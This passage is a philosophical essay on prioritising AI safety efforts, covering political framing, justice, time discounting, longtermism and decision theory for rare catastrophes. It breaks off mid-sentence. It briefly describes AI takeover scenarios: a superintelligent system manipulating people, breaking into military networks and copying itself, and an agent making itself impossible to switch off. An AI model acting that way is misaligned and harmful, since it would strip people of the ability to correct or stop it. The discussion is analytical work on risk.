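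### Whether a broad label is easier to dismiss

Albergotti also worries that if "AI safety" covers both bioweapons and the ethnic mix of generated pictures, people who oppose efforts to control the ethnic mix may also reject efforts to prevent bioweapons. In early 2024, people ridiculed Google's Gemini model for depicting America's founding fathers as Black, and some advocates of AI safety feared that the ridicule would spread to everything else called "AI safety".

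Later events give this some support. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, disruption to jobs and biosecurity under the heading of safety, as Wang notes, and it also required companies to test their models and share the results with the government. President Trump revoked the whole order on the first day of his second term, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, which ended the testing requirements. But the breadth of Biden's order may have made no difference, because Trump replaced it with an order about "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI, and a narrow testing rule would have been a barrier too.

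Michigan Public (2025) reported that in July 2025 the administration planned to remove references to diversity, climate change and misinformation from the federal guidelines on AI safety. The plan is an attack on the broad concept, but it also suggests that hostile officials can cut the parts they dislike and leave the rest.

The best reply to Albergotti is that a narrow label gives little protection. In early 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the AI company Anthropic let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". According to Nextgov's *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (2026), Hegseth presented this dispute over the terms of a military contract as a fight against "woke AI". Later that year, Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) described online attacks accusing people who warn about AI of promoting left-wing or globalist agendas.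 He found industry insiders and political groups behind much of the campaign. A careful definition is unlikely to deter opponents this motivated.

A narrow label also loses allies. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that if the public hears "AI safety" as "preventing extinction", people who doubt the forecasts may resist safety measures that they would otherwise support. Nelson made a similar case for breadth, since there was some support in both American parties for addressing young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers.

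A particular danger at least partly changed the Trump administration's mind. By May 2026, Platformer reported, officials were discussing safety standards for new models because Anthropic's Mythos had become so good at finding ways to exploit software flaws. This fits what Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, advised Albergotti, which was to be precise and to talk about deepfakes if the concern is deepfakes. Supporters of the merits-only view can follow this advice because they want a common standard for comparing efforts, and they can apply one however campaigners describe their concerns.

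### Power, legitimacy and justice

The objection from justice is more fundamental, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini place some moral questions outside AI safety to show that their definition isn't trivially broad. They say that work on power and legitimacy doesn't naturally fit the language of reducing harm, and that accountability measures aim mainly at justice for people AI has already harmed. Their definition does include harms from the concentration of power in private hands. If a few firms use their control of AI to impoverish everyone else, that falls under AI safety, but whether those firms have any right to so much control, even if they use it kindly, is a question for another field.

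Harding and Kirk-Giannini can fairly reply that "outside AI safety" doesn't mean "unimportant", and that one piece of work can belong to several fields. But there is still a problem with their account of who should advise politicians. In the Safe Scenario, experts are heard to the extent that they know how to prevent harm. A woman whom the hiring tool rejected may not know how to prevent such harm in future, but she has a claim to be heard because it happened to her. The Safe Scenario includes no reason to listen to her, even though it is compatible with doing so.

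Silva and Oduro ask who decides what counts as serious. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he represented all of humanity. In AI safety, they say, this affects whose suffering people call a catastrophe and whose they call bias. They point to the frameworks AI companies use to set out when they would hold back a model. Most include triggers for biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination, however widespread. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) similarly treat talk of safety as a product of corporate power, and ask researchers to put accountability, equity and justice first.

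Some of this is an argument for the Safety Conception, which would count racial harm as a full part of AI safety. But not every critic wants racial harm included under that label. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, was uneasy even with this broader definition because the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

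Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a reason for such unease in a footnote. They say that AI safety largely takes for granted that certain outcomes are harmful and measurable, and often leaves out work that challenges these assumptions. That omission matters little for a burn or a stolen password, but it matters more for discrimination, because people disagree about what fairness requires and whether it can be quantified. A ranking by expected harm depends on answers to those questions, so whoever supplies them decides much of the result.

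A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Suppose a company's hiring tool wrongly rejected 500 women. The company can afford either to review their applications or to improve a different product, but not both. Improving the product would spare its customers slightly more harm in total, so on the merits-only view the company should do that. Most people would say the company owes something to the 500 women, and that it can't meet that obligation by helping someone else.

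One reply is to include justice in the calculation, by counting an injustice as an extra harm or by giving more weight to people who are badly off. This changes the ranking, but it makes the rule less simple than it looked, and people who disagree about justice will disagree about the weights. It is probably better to limit the rule's scope. A foundation with no past wrongs to put right can reasonably ask only how much harm its money will prevent. The company with the hiring tool must first put right the wrong it did, and a government has duties to each citizen that it can't neglect, even to prevent more harm overall.

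## Moral theory: whether a later harm counts for less

Anyone who ranks efforts by the harm they prevent has to compare harms at different dates. Suppose one project would prevent 1,000 deaths five years from now, and another would just as surely prevent 1,000 deaths fifty years from now. The two are equal if we only count deaths, but many economists would value the earlier project more because they apply a discount rate, a percentage by which a future benefit loses value for each year of waiting. At 3 per cent a year, the deaths in five years count as about 863 today and the deaths in fifty years count as about 228 (1,000 divided by 1.03 fifty times), which makes the earlier project look almost four times as valuable.

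Whether anyone should accept that result depends on the reasons behind the 3 per cent.

### What goes into a discount rate

Most economists build the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who published it in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the discount rate on consumption, which means goods and services, including some that have no market price, such as clean air.
- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the percentage by which the weight of people's well-being falls with each year of delay.
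- g is the yearly growth in average consumption per person.
- η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

The value we now place on an extra dollar in 2076 depends on both terms on the right. If people keep getting richer, the good an extra dollar does them falls by roughly ηg a year. The weight we now give to their well-being falls by δ for each year further in the future.

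Small differences in these numbers have large effects. Greaves's survey *Discounting for climate change* compares the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, who disagreed about how much to spend on cutting emissions. Stern's rate was 1.4 per cent (0.1 + 1 × 1.3) and Nordhaus's was 5 per cent (1 + 2 × 2). A million dollars of damage a century from now is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $7,600 at Nordhaus's. Only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between them comes from δ, and the rest comes from how rich they expected people to become and how much they thought that mattered.

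The ηg term discounts future consumption because a richer person gets less out of an extra dollar. It gives no direct reason to discount deaths, since a richer person doesn't lose less by dying. Counting 1,000 deaths in fifty years as 228 deaths today, when they are otherwise alike, therefore means accepting a pure time preference of 3 per cent a year.

### The case against pure time preference

The oldest objection to counting a later harm for less is that its date is morally irrelevant. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, held that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. His one qualification was that our effects on later people are less certain. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Many philosophers who reject Sidgwick's utilitarianism, including John Rawls, agree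 with him on this point.

The economist Tyler Cowen made an argument that relies less on intuition. Greaves explains it with Sarah, who could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else's would change. The later life therefore seems plainly the better outcome, but with a positive δ it can count as the worse one.

Pure time preference also has odd results when applied to the past. If harms count for more the further back they lie, then at 3 per cent a year a death 200 years ago was as bad as about 369 deaths today. If past harms instead count the same as present ones, judgements change as the present moves. Someone may refuse on Monday to give up one doughnut on Tuesday for two on Wednesday, then think on Wednesday that two would have been better, even though they have learned nothing new and could have predicted this regret on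 Monday.

Discounting also sets living people's interests against each other, although people often describe the issue as a conflict between the living and the unborn. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out that generations overlap, so any policy with a positive δ favours older people over younger ones alive at the same time. At 3 per cent, a mother's lifetime well-being would count about twice as much as that of a daughter born 25 years later.

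### Families, contemporaries and the bunker

According to the strongest defences of counting later harms for less, everyone's well-being is equally valuable from a universal point of view, but we don't always have to take that point of view. Parents may care more about their own child than about a stranger without thinking that the stranger has a lower moral status. Mogensen, in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, extends this to generations. The next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and the ties weaken with each generation. If we may favour close relatives over distant ones, we may give each generation somewhat less weight than the one before.

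Parfit had raised two objections to this idea. The first was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm, as opposed to giving benefits. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since most people think it much worse to turn a runaway trolley onto one's own child than onto a stranger. Parfit's second, stronger objection was that we owe something even to complete strangers, so a distant descendant can't count for less than a stranger does now. A constant discount rate would eventually go below that minimum. At 1.5 per cent a year, one of us would count as much as 1,710 people living 500 years from now, but we don't think one of us counts as much as 1,710 strangers alive today. Mogensen accepts this objection and concludes that the weight we give to later people should fall for a while and then level off, plausibly never going below 1/500.

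Another difficulty is that most future people are not descendants of any particular person or country. Mogensen answers that when humanity acts together, as it might on climate change or on risks from AI, all future people are descendants of the group. That may be right for a treaty, but it is much less help to one foundation deciding whether to spend its money on strangers now or strangers later. Even where the argument works, the degree of kinship is the reason to give later harms less weight, and the date is only a proxy for it.

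Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the bolder view that closeness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He imagines a person who can disarm only one of two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 in seventy years. Many people Lloyd asked would save the 5,000. He explains that we have a special obligation to our contemporaries, somewhat like those based on friendship or nationality, because we and they can affect much of the same future.

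This relationship is weak, though. Friends have done things together and fellow citizens share institutions, but the person in the bunker has nothing in common with the 5,000 except being alive at the same time. Mogensen considers a similar idea, that people who live through the same historical moment owe each other some solidarity, and thinks any reasons based on it must be very weak.

Lloyd also appeals to surveys, particularly one by the psychologist Shane Frederick. When Frederick asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, 64 per cent called them equally bad. Critics of discounting often quote that figure, but Lloyd replies that respondents were judging how bad the deaths are, not which one we have the stronger duty to prevent. On another question, the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives in 100 years to match one that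 saved 100 lives this year. Frederick worried that merely asking such a question suggests that later lives should count for less. He also worried that people may have doubted whether the later lives would be saved, which is a judgement about probability.

Even taken at face value, these intuitions support low discount rates. Preferring to save 100 lives now over anything under 324 lives a century from now implies a rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. Saving the 5,000 instead of the 6,000 requires only about 0.26 per cent. Lloyd also thinks the discount must level off, because otherwise we should save one person today even if it meant letting a billion die at some sufficiently distant date.

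Economists also defend a positive δ on more practical grounds, arguing that impartiality demands too much. Kenneth Arrow calculated that on certain plausible assumptions it would require people to save two-thirds of their income for their successors. As Greaves notes, these successors would probably be richer than the savers, so the demand looks stranger than the familiar one that rich people should give to the poor. But one can avoid it by using a higher η, so that benefits to richer people count for less, or by holding that morality doesn't require anyone to maximise the total good. Neither option requires treating a death in 2076 as less important than a death today.

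### What tends to come with a later date

Much of the appeal of discounting later harms probably comes from things that usually accompany delay. These should be considered separately because they affect a decision in different ways.

*The harm may never arrive.* A company may withdraw the dangerous product, or some other disaster may strike first. This does justify a lower weight. Stern's δ of 0.1 per cent was an allowance of this kind, for the yearly chance that humanity becomes extinct. Over fifty years it reduces 1,000 deaths to about 951. Governments also combine such allowances with pure time preference, as in the rate on well-being in HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis*. It is clearer to estimate the probability of each harm directly, because uncertainty doesn't rise at a steady percentage a year, and discounting for it would count it twice if the estimate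 already included it.

*Later people may be richer.* If they are, a financial loss to them counts for less. Losses to later people count for more if growth is negative, because ηg is then negative too. Even when later people are richer on average, the people harmed may not be. A clerk in a poor country who loses a job to software in 2045 may well be poorer than the people in California who could have paid for retraining.

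*Later people may be better equipped.* A vaccine developed in 2035 could make a pathogen released in 2040 much less deadly. That would reduce the expected number of deaths, but each death would still count in full.

*We may be able to act later and know more.* This is a reason to wait, but it doesn't affect how much the harm matters. Lloyd discusses a health service that can buy a patented drug now or wait ten years for the patent to expire, when the same money will save more lives. Waiting doesn't imply that patients ten years from now matter more than today's. Similarly, a foundation that earns 5 per cent a year can spend more than eleven times as much in fifty years, which is a good reason to hold some money back if it will still buy protection then.

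For AI, that last condition is often the doubtful one. An auditor can correct a biased hiring tool next year, though the delay harms the people it rejects in the meantime. If an agent has made itself impossible to switch off, nobody will be able to use the savings. There is also no reason to wait, whatever the discount rate, if the remedy will take as long to develop as the harm will take to arrive.

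### People who do not yet exist

The later victims discussed so far have a definite claim not to be harmed, but it is disputed whether people born long after a decision have such a claim. Suppose a legislature decides this year not to break up the largest AI companies. Over time the decision affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. By 2200, perhaps nobody alive would have existed had the legislature decided otherwise. Someone living then, with little power or income but a life worth living, can't complain that the decision made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born.

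This is Parfit's non-identity problem. It makes difficulties for anyone who understands harm as a setback to someone's interests, because the decision seems to have set back nobody's. Lloyd mentions a defence of discounting by Duncan Purves that relies on this problem. On this defence, the later people live, the more likely they are to owe their existence to a policy, and so to have some reason to be glad of it.

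Most philosophers, including Parfit, conclude that the ordinary idea of harm is too narrow here, and that effects on the well-being of future people matter whoever those people turn out to be. Mogensen, who uses the problem against Parfit, similarly argues that it is a difficulty for theories that give special importance to *inflicting harm*, but doesn't show that the welfare of later people doesn't matter morally. Another possible answer is that one can wrong people by bringing them into a condition that violates their rights, even if they are glad to be alive.

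The problem also leaves out many AI harms. Nearly everyone who will be over twenty in 2046 has already been born, so it does not arise for them. A terrorist who releases a pathogen in 2100 harms the victims in the ordinary way, because they already exist and would otherwise have gone on living. The problem does arise for a legislature that failed to regulate the technology decades before those victims were born.

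Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. If only people who exist at some time can have a complaint, preventing those generations wrongs nobody, and extinction is about as bad as eight billion deaths. It is much worse if the happy lives that never happen are also a loss. The usual discounting model can't settle this. As Greaves points out, it takes population size as given, and using it to compare populations of different sizes assumes that adding good lives makes the world better.

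### Longtermism and Thorstad's replies

Longtermism relies heavily on counting those lives. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and William MacAskill argued that in the most important decisions we face, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future, meaning roughly the time beyond the next hundred years. They reason that if humanity survives, vastly more people may live after us than are alive now, that each of them matters as much as we do, and that some of our actions can predictably change their prospects, for instance by making extinction less likely or by influencing the values of very powerful AI systems. Suppose 100 trillion people are still to come. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth 100,000 lives in expectation, if such tiny probabilities should be weighed like any others. Few charities that help people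 today could match that with a modest budget.

A constant rate of pure time preference would defeat the argument, since at 1.5 per cent a person living 1,000 years from now counts about a three-millionth as much as someone alive today. The argument survives the more careful defences of discounting. With Mogensen's floor of 1/500, those 100 trillion people still count as 200 billion, about twenty-five times the number now alive. Mogensen himself notes that large future populations could continue to dominate the calculation.

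The philosopher David Thorstad has made more effective replies, which don't depend on discounting. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he grants that the future matters and asks how much of it we should expect to get. Let v be the value of one century of human life and p the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − p, the next one as well with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Weighting each century's value by these probabilities and adding the results gives an expected value of v(1 − p)/p. If p is 20 per cent, that is the value of only four centuries.

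Suppose we could remove this century's risk completely and leave the later risks as they are. The expected future rises from four centuries to five, so the gain is v, the value of a single century. Halving this century's risk gains half of v. These gains are the same for any value of p, so a higher estimate of the risk doesn't make reducing it by a given fraction more valuable. A constant risk of extinction acts much like a discount rate, and 20 per cent a century equals about 0.22 per cent a year.

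A longtermist can restore astronomical stakes only by expecting that the danger is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there for a very long time. Some expect this because they think a well-controlled superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers. Thorstad doubts that the available arguments support so much confidence. In *The Scope of Longtermism*, he adds that actions with large and predictable effects on the far future are rare, though he accepts the search for dangerous asteroids as a good example of one.

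His replies are persuasive against the claim that any small reduction in extinction risk outweighs everything else, but they don't undermine ordinary concern about extinction. Half the value of a century amounts to the lives of several billion people, and a project that could secure that much value would be an extremely good use of money.

### How late the "long-term" harms are

The debate about discounting developed around climate change and nuclear waste, where the relevant periods are centuries. For AI they may be far shorter. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply revised its estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather use without any human researchers than employ the best human team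 without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical speed and that AI caused most of the increase.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey about AI that outperforms a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong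 record of prediction, gave 2047.

These forecasts are about different milestones, which partly explains the gap between 2027 and 2050. The panel also answered half a year earlier and may have been too cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had been much too slow and AI experts somewhat too slow. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has expected progress to be faster than it was. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the speed in the group's earlier scenario.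 They later raised that figure to about 75 per cent.

The moral question doesn't depend on which forecast is right. The table uses dates from both and shows how much 1,000 deaths in each year would count for when discounted to the end of 2026. The discount rates are the 3 per cent from the opening example, the 1.2 per cent implied by Frederick's median respondent, and Stern's 0.1 per cent.

| Year of the deaths | At 3% | At 1.2% | At 0.1% |
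|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 943 | 977 | 998 |
| 2039 | 681 | 858 | 987 |
| 2050 | 492 | 754 | 976 |
| 2065 | 316 | 632 | 962 |

The forecasts give dates for a capability, and a catastrophe might come years after it or not at all. That uncertainty belongs in the estimate of probability. Delay by itself makes little difference. Even with a pure time preference of 3 per cent a year, which hardly any philosopher would defend, deaths in 2050 count about half as much as deaths today. The harms people compare often differ in size by a factor of thousands, and estimates of their probability can differ as much. Delay therefore can't explain why someone would give loss of control a hundredth of the attention that biased software gets, though they could have another good reason, such as thinking it very unlikely or thinking that nothing useful can be done about it yet.

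Taking such harms seriously does not require longtermism either. Suppose a person cares only about people alive today and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill all eight billion of them in 2040. The expected loss is 80 million deaths, or about 53 million after discounting at 3 per cent. Many people reject the 1 per cent estimate, but that is a dispute about evidence and does not depend on the value of future generations. Longtermism matters more in a narrower comparison, posed by Parfit, between a disaster that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody. A person concerned only with the living would see the second as slightly worse, while a longtermist would see it as vastly worse.

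If the shorter forecasts are right, discounting even gives some of the harms that people call long-term more weight than some effects of today's systems. At a 3 per cent rate, deaths caused by a runaway agent in 2028 would lose almost none of their weight. Today's hiring software affects the careers and pensions of the people it rejects, and many of those effects will come in the 2040s and 2050s, so they would lose about half of theirs.

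## Decision theory: whether severe and uncertain harms are a special case

Because a harm matters almost as much if it happens later, any large difference in priority must come from something else, usually how bad the harm would be or how likely it is. The standard way to combine these two factors is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*).

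Suppose a foundation has $10 million and two applicants, each of whom needs all of it.

- *Programme A* would correct the software that some hospitals use to decide which patients to see first. It will certainly prevent 50 deaths.
- *Programme B* would make it harder to get an AI system's help with a biological weapon. It would lower the chance of an attack that kills 10 million people by 1 in 100,000.

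Programme B prevents 100 deaths in expectation (10 million divided by 100,000), twice as many as A. This figure depends on how much the programme reduces the chance of an attack, here by 1 in 100,000, for example from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent. If the reduction were 5 in a million, B would prevent 50 expected deaths, the same as A. Few people would claim to know such a figure to within a factor of ten. If the foundation's estimate is ten times too high, and the true reduction is 1 in a million, B prevents only 10 expected deaths and A is five times better.

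Many people would choose A even if they trusted the estimate, because B will almost certainly achieve nothing. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation Open Philanthropy, argues in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that a donor should resist this preference, because an investor who loses everything goes bankrupt but a donor whose project fails suffers no such special penalty. If 100,000 foundations faced the same choice about 100,000 separate dangers, they would save 5 million people by all choosing A, but by all choosing B they would probably prevent about one catastrophe and save 10 million. This comparison is less convincing when the danger is a single event that happens once or not at all.

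On the merits-only view, the foundation should choose B and change its mind if the estimate falls below 5 in a million. Some people think this simple calculation doesn't take catastrophes seriously enough, while others think it lets speculation outweigh what we know.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Hospitals can withdraw faulty software, but nobody can recall a powerful AI model once people have downloaded it. This difference matters because an irreversible decision takes away options that people would otherwise have later.

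Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company publish such a model. If the model is harmless, publication brings benefits worth $10 billion. There is a 5 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case publication does $100 billion of damage. The expected value of publishing is $4.5 billion (95 per cent of 10, minus 5 per cent of 100), so publishing looks worthwhile. Now suppose a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefits of a harmless model by $1 billion. Waiting is worth $8.55 billion (95 per cent of 9), because the government would then allow publication only if the model were harmless. If the company could instead withdraw a dangerous model after $2 billion of damage, publishing at once would be worth $9.4 billion (95 per cent of 10, minus 5 per cent of 2), and there would be no reason to wait.

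Option value, the economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open, is a good reason for extra caution about irreversible harms, but that caution follows from the calculation once it includes the later decision. Harms that are not catastrophes can be irreversible too, including each of the 50 deaths that Programme A would prevent. Restrictions can also be hard to undo. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that strict controls on AI could permanently expand what governments may forbid people to build and publish.

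Extinction is irreversible in a stronger sense than a disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity, because the survivors of such a disaster could rebuild, and civilisation might last for a very long time. This is why Parfit thought that going from 99 per cent dead to everyone dead would be much worse than going from no deaths to 99 per cent dead.

If Parfit is right, a disaster that leaves no survivors is worse by far more than the extra deaths would account for. A calculation can reflect this by assigning extinction a much larger disvalue. But this gives no special status to catastrophes in general. An attack that kills 10 million people would not receive the larger disvalue, and neither would a faulty hospital program, because both leave survivors.

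Extinction also rules out learning from the first failure. Engineers made aircraft and operating theatres safer by studying what went wrong and writing checklists. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that if superintelligent AI does threaten our existence, humanity "likely gets only one chance to get the response right". People working on the problem therefore need to experiment on weaker systems and leave wide safety margins, and they should expect some of their methods to fail the first time. Having only one chance also makes failure more likely than it would be for a familiar technology. That is a reason to raise the probability in the calculation, and there is no need to give each death more weight as well.

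### A low bar for paying attention

In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price thought this broke a basic rule of safety. The rule, as Price (2024) states it in *Big bang, low bar*, is roughly that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster seals, had warned that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials responded that they were appalled, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that might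 threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He calls even this a very crude upper limit.

The aviation figure is hard to apply because it is a risk per flight, and Price doesn't say what corresponds to a flight. A threshold of 1 in 10 million for each new model would be far stricter than the same threshold for each conversation. The rule is sound, though, and follows from expected harm. A 1 in 10 chance of 50 deaths and a 1 in 2 million chance of 10 million deaths both amount to five expected deaths, so anyone who would look into the first should also look into the second.

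Price goes further and says the rule puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is so dangerous. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price says that *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise to rule out a disaster with the certainty the stakes require.

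This is a strong case for investigating, which costs little, but it doesn't show that the foundation should choose Programme B. The emergency room can examine everyone with chest pain because most of them go home after a few tests. If the hospital gave them all open-heart surgery, it would do more harm than good.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that investigation can produce better estimates. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

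Probability estimates can come from past frequency, theory or personal judgement. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, but there is no set of events similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them work out how often a much larger one should occur, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI will develop or whether people will lose control of it. That leaves personal judgement, which other people might trust if the forecaster has been right before.

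The judgements vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero.

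Forecasters' past success can't show who is right, because it is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. That forecaster will exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet under a common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better.

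*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by someone who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, mainly argues that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. When Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", readers can't tell whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Numbers also show how opinion changes. The combined Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Newspapers were meanwhile printing confident predictions both ways.

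The reply is right about vagueness, but the invasion is a poor parallel because that forecast could be checked within weeks. Forecasts of AI's abilities are more like the invasion forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they can be useful. They also say that if we trust any estimates of extinction, we should trust those of the superforecasters. That advice looks weaker now that superforecasters have badly underestimated the speed of AI progress, although this error doesn't show that their extinction estimates are wrong.

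The lack of evidence doesn't support a low estimate either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that projecting from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the projection would reflect today's technology, not the systems people fear. Price adds that risk managers constantly have to use rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

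Suppose the foundation thinks Programme B might reduce the chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and has no idea which. The programme would then prevent 1,000, 100 or 10 expected deaths, an average of 370, which makes it much better than Programme A. But nine-tenths of that average comes from the most optimistic guess. If the foundation decides that this guess has no support, and that the programme is as likely to do nothing at all, the average falls to about 37 and A is the better choice. The calculation is still meaningful despite the uncertainty, but the foundation should spend most of its effort on checking the highest figure.

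Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that anyone who wants to ban the release of certain models must therefore justify the probabilities behind the ban. Price puts the burden of proof on the opposite side, but the two positions are compatible if Price's low bar applies to deciding what to investigate and the higher bar applies only to coercion. The higher bar is a problem if the evidence needed to justify a restriction arrives only after the disaster, a possibility Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge at the start of their essay.

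Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that help whatever the risk turns out to be, which they call resilience. In the 2026 essay these include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids defend their computers. A reader commenting on the earlier essay asked whether policies shouldn't also be good enough if the risk is *high*. DNA screening might pass that test for biological weapons. It is harder to see what resilience would mean against a system that people can't switch off, and here the disagreement is about facts. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their premises, including their doubts that superintelligence is possible and their confidence that people could control it without giving it the right goals.

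### Whether extinction is too unlikely to matter

Some critics are willing to estimate the probability and think it is very low. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers grant that a superintelligent system could in principle kill everyone. They then find that one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or consuming it, or changing its environment.

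People supply AI's electricity and chips, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep us alive. To manage without us, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Robotics has developed much more slowly than software, and Richards and colleagues expect many opportunities, which they call checkpoints, for people to stop along the way. They accept that AI in charge of nuclear weapons could kill millions, but flawed and fairly stupid software could do that too.

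Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligent system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. The earlier checkpoint, deciding not to build such a system, requires people to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

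The second point is stronger. The first relies heavily on defining superintelligence as greatly surpassing us at everything, which includes outwitting us. Even a brilliant manipulator would need people to mine copper, which makes a sudden takeover harder to imagine. That need is much less of an obstacle if companies gradually automate the mines to save money. Checkpoints also protect us only if someone watches them, and watching them is itself work on existential risk.

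Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI with a large asteroid strike, on which the world spends little because it is so improbable. They think research on extinction by AI should continue, but that the risk shouldn't become a global priority like pandemics or nuclear war. Much of this is consistent with the merits-only view. If they are right about the probability, projects on runaway agents will prevent less expected harm and should get less money. Programme B would be unaffected, because a terrorist doesn't need a superintelligent system.

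### When tiny probabilities take over

In the *Noema* essay, Richards and colleagues also object to the calculation itself. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero outweighs every other problem. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

Infinite values are easy to avoid, because eight billion deaths is a finite number. A 1 in a billion reduction in the chance of losing everyone alive would prevent eight expected deaths, far fewer than Programme A. But very large finite values cause the same trouble as infinite ones. In a story by Beckstead and Thomas, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with a probability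 0.1 per cent lower again, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile. The person makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for an unimaginably long life that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

They prove that every theory for comparing such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

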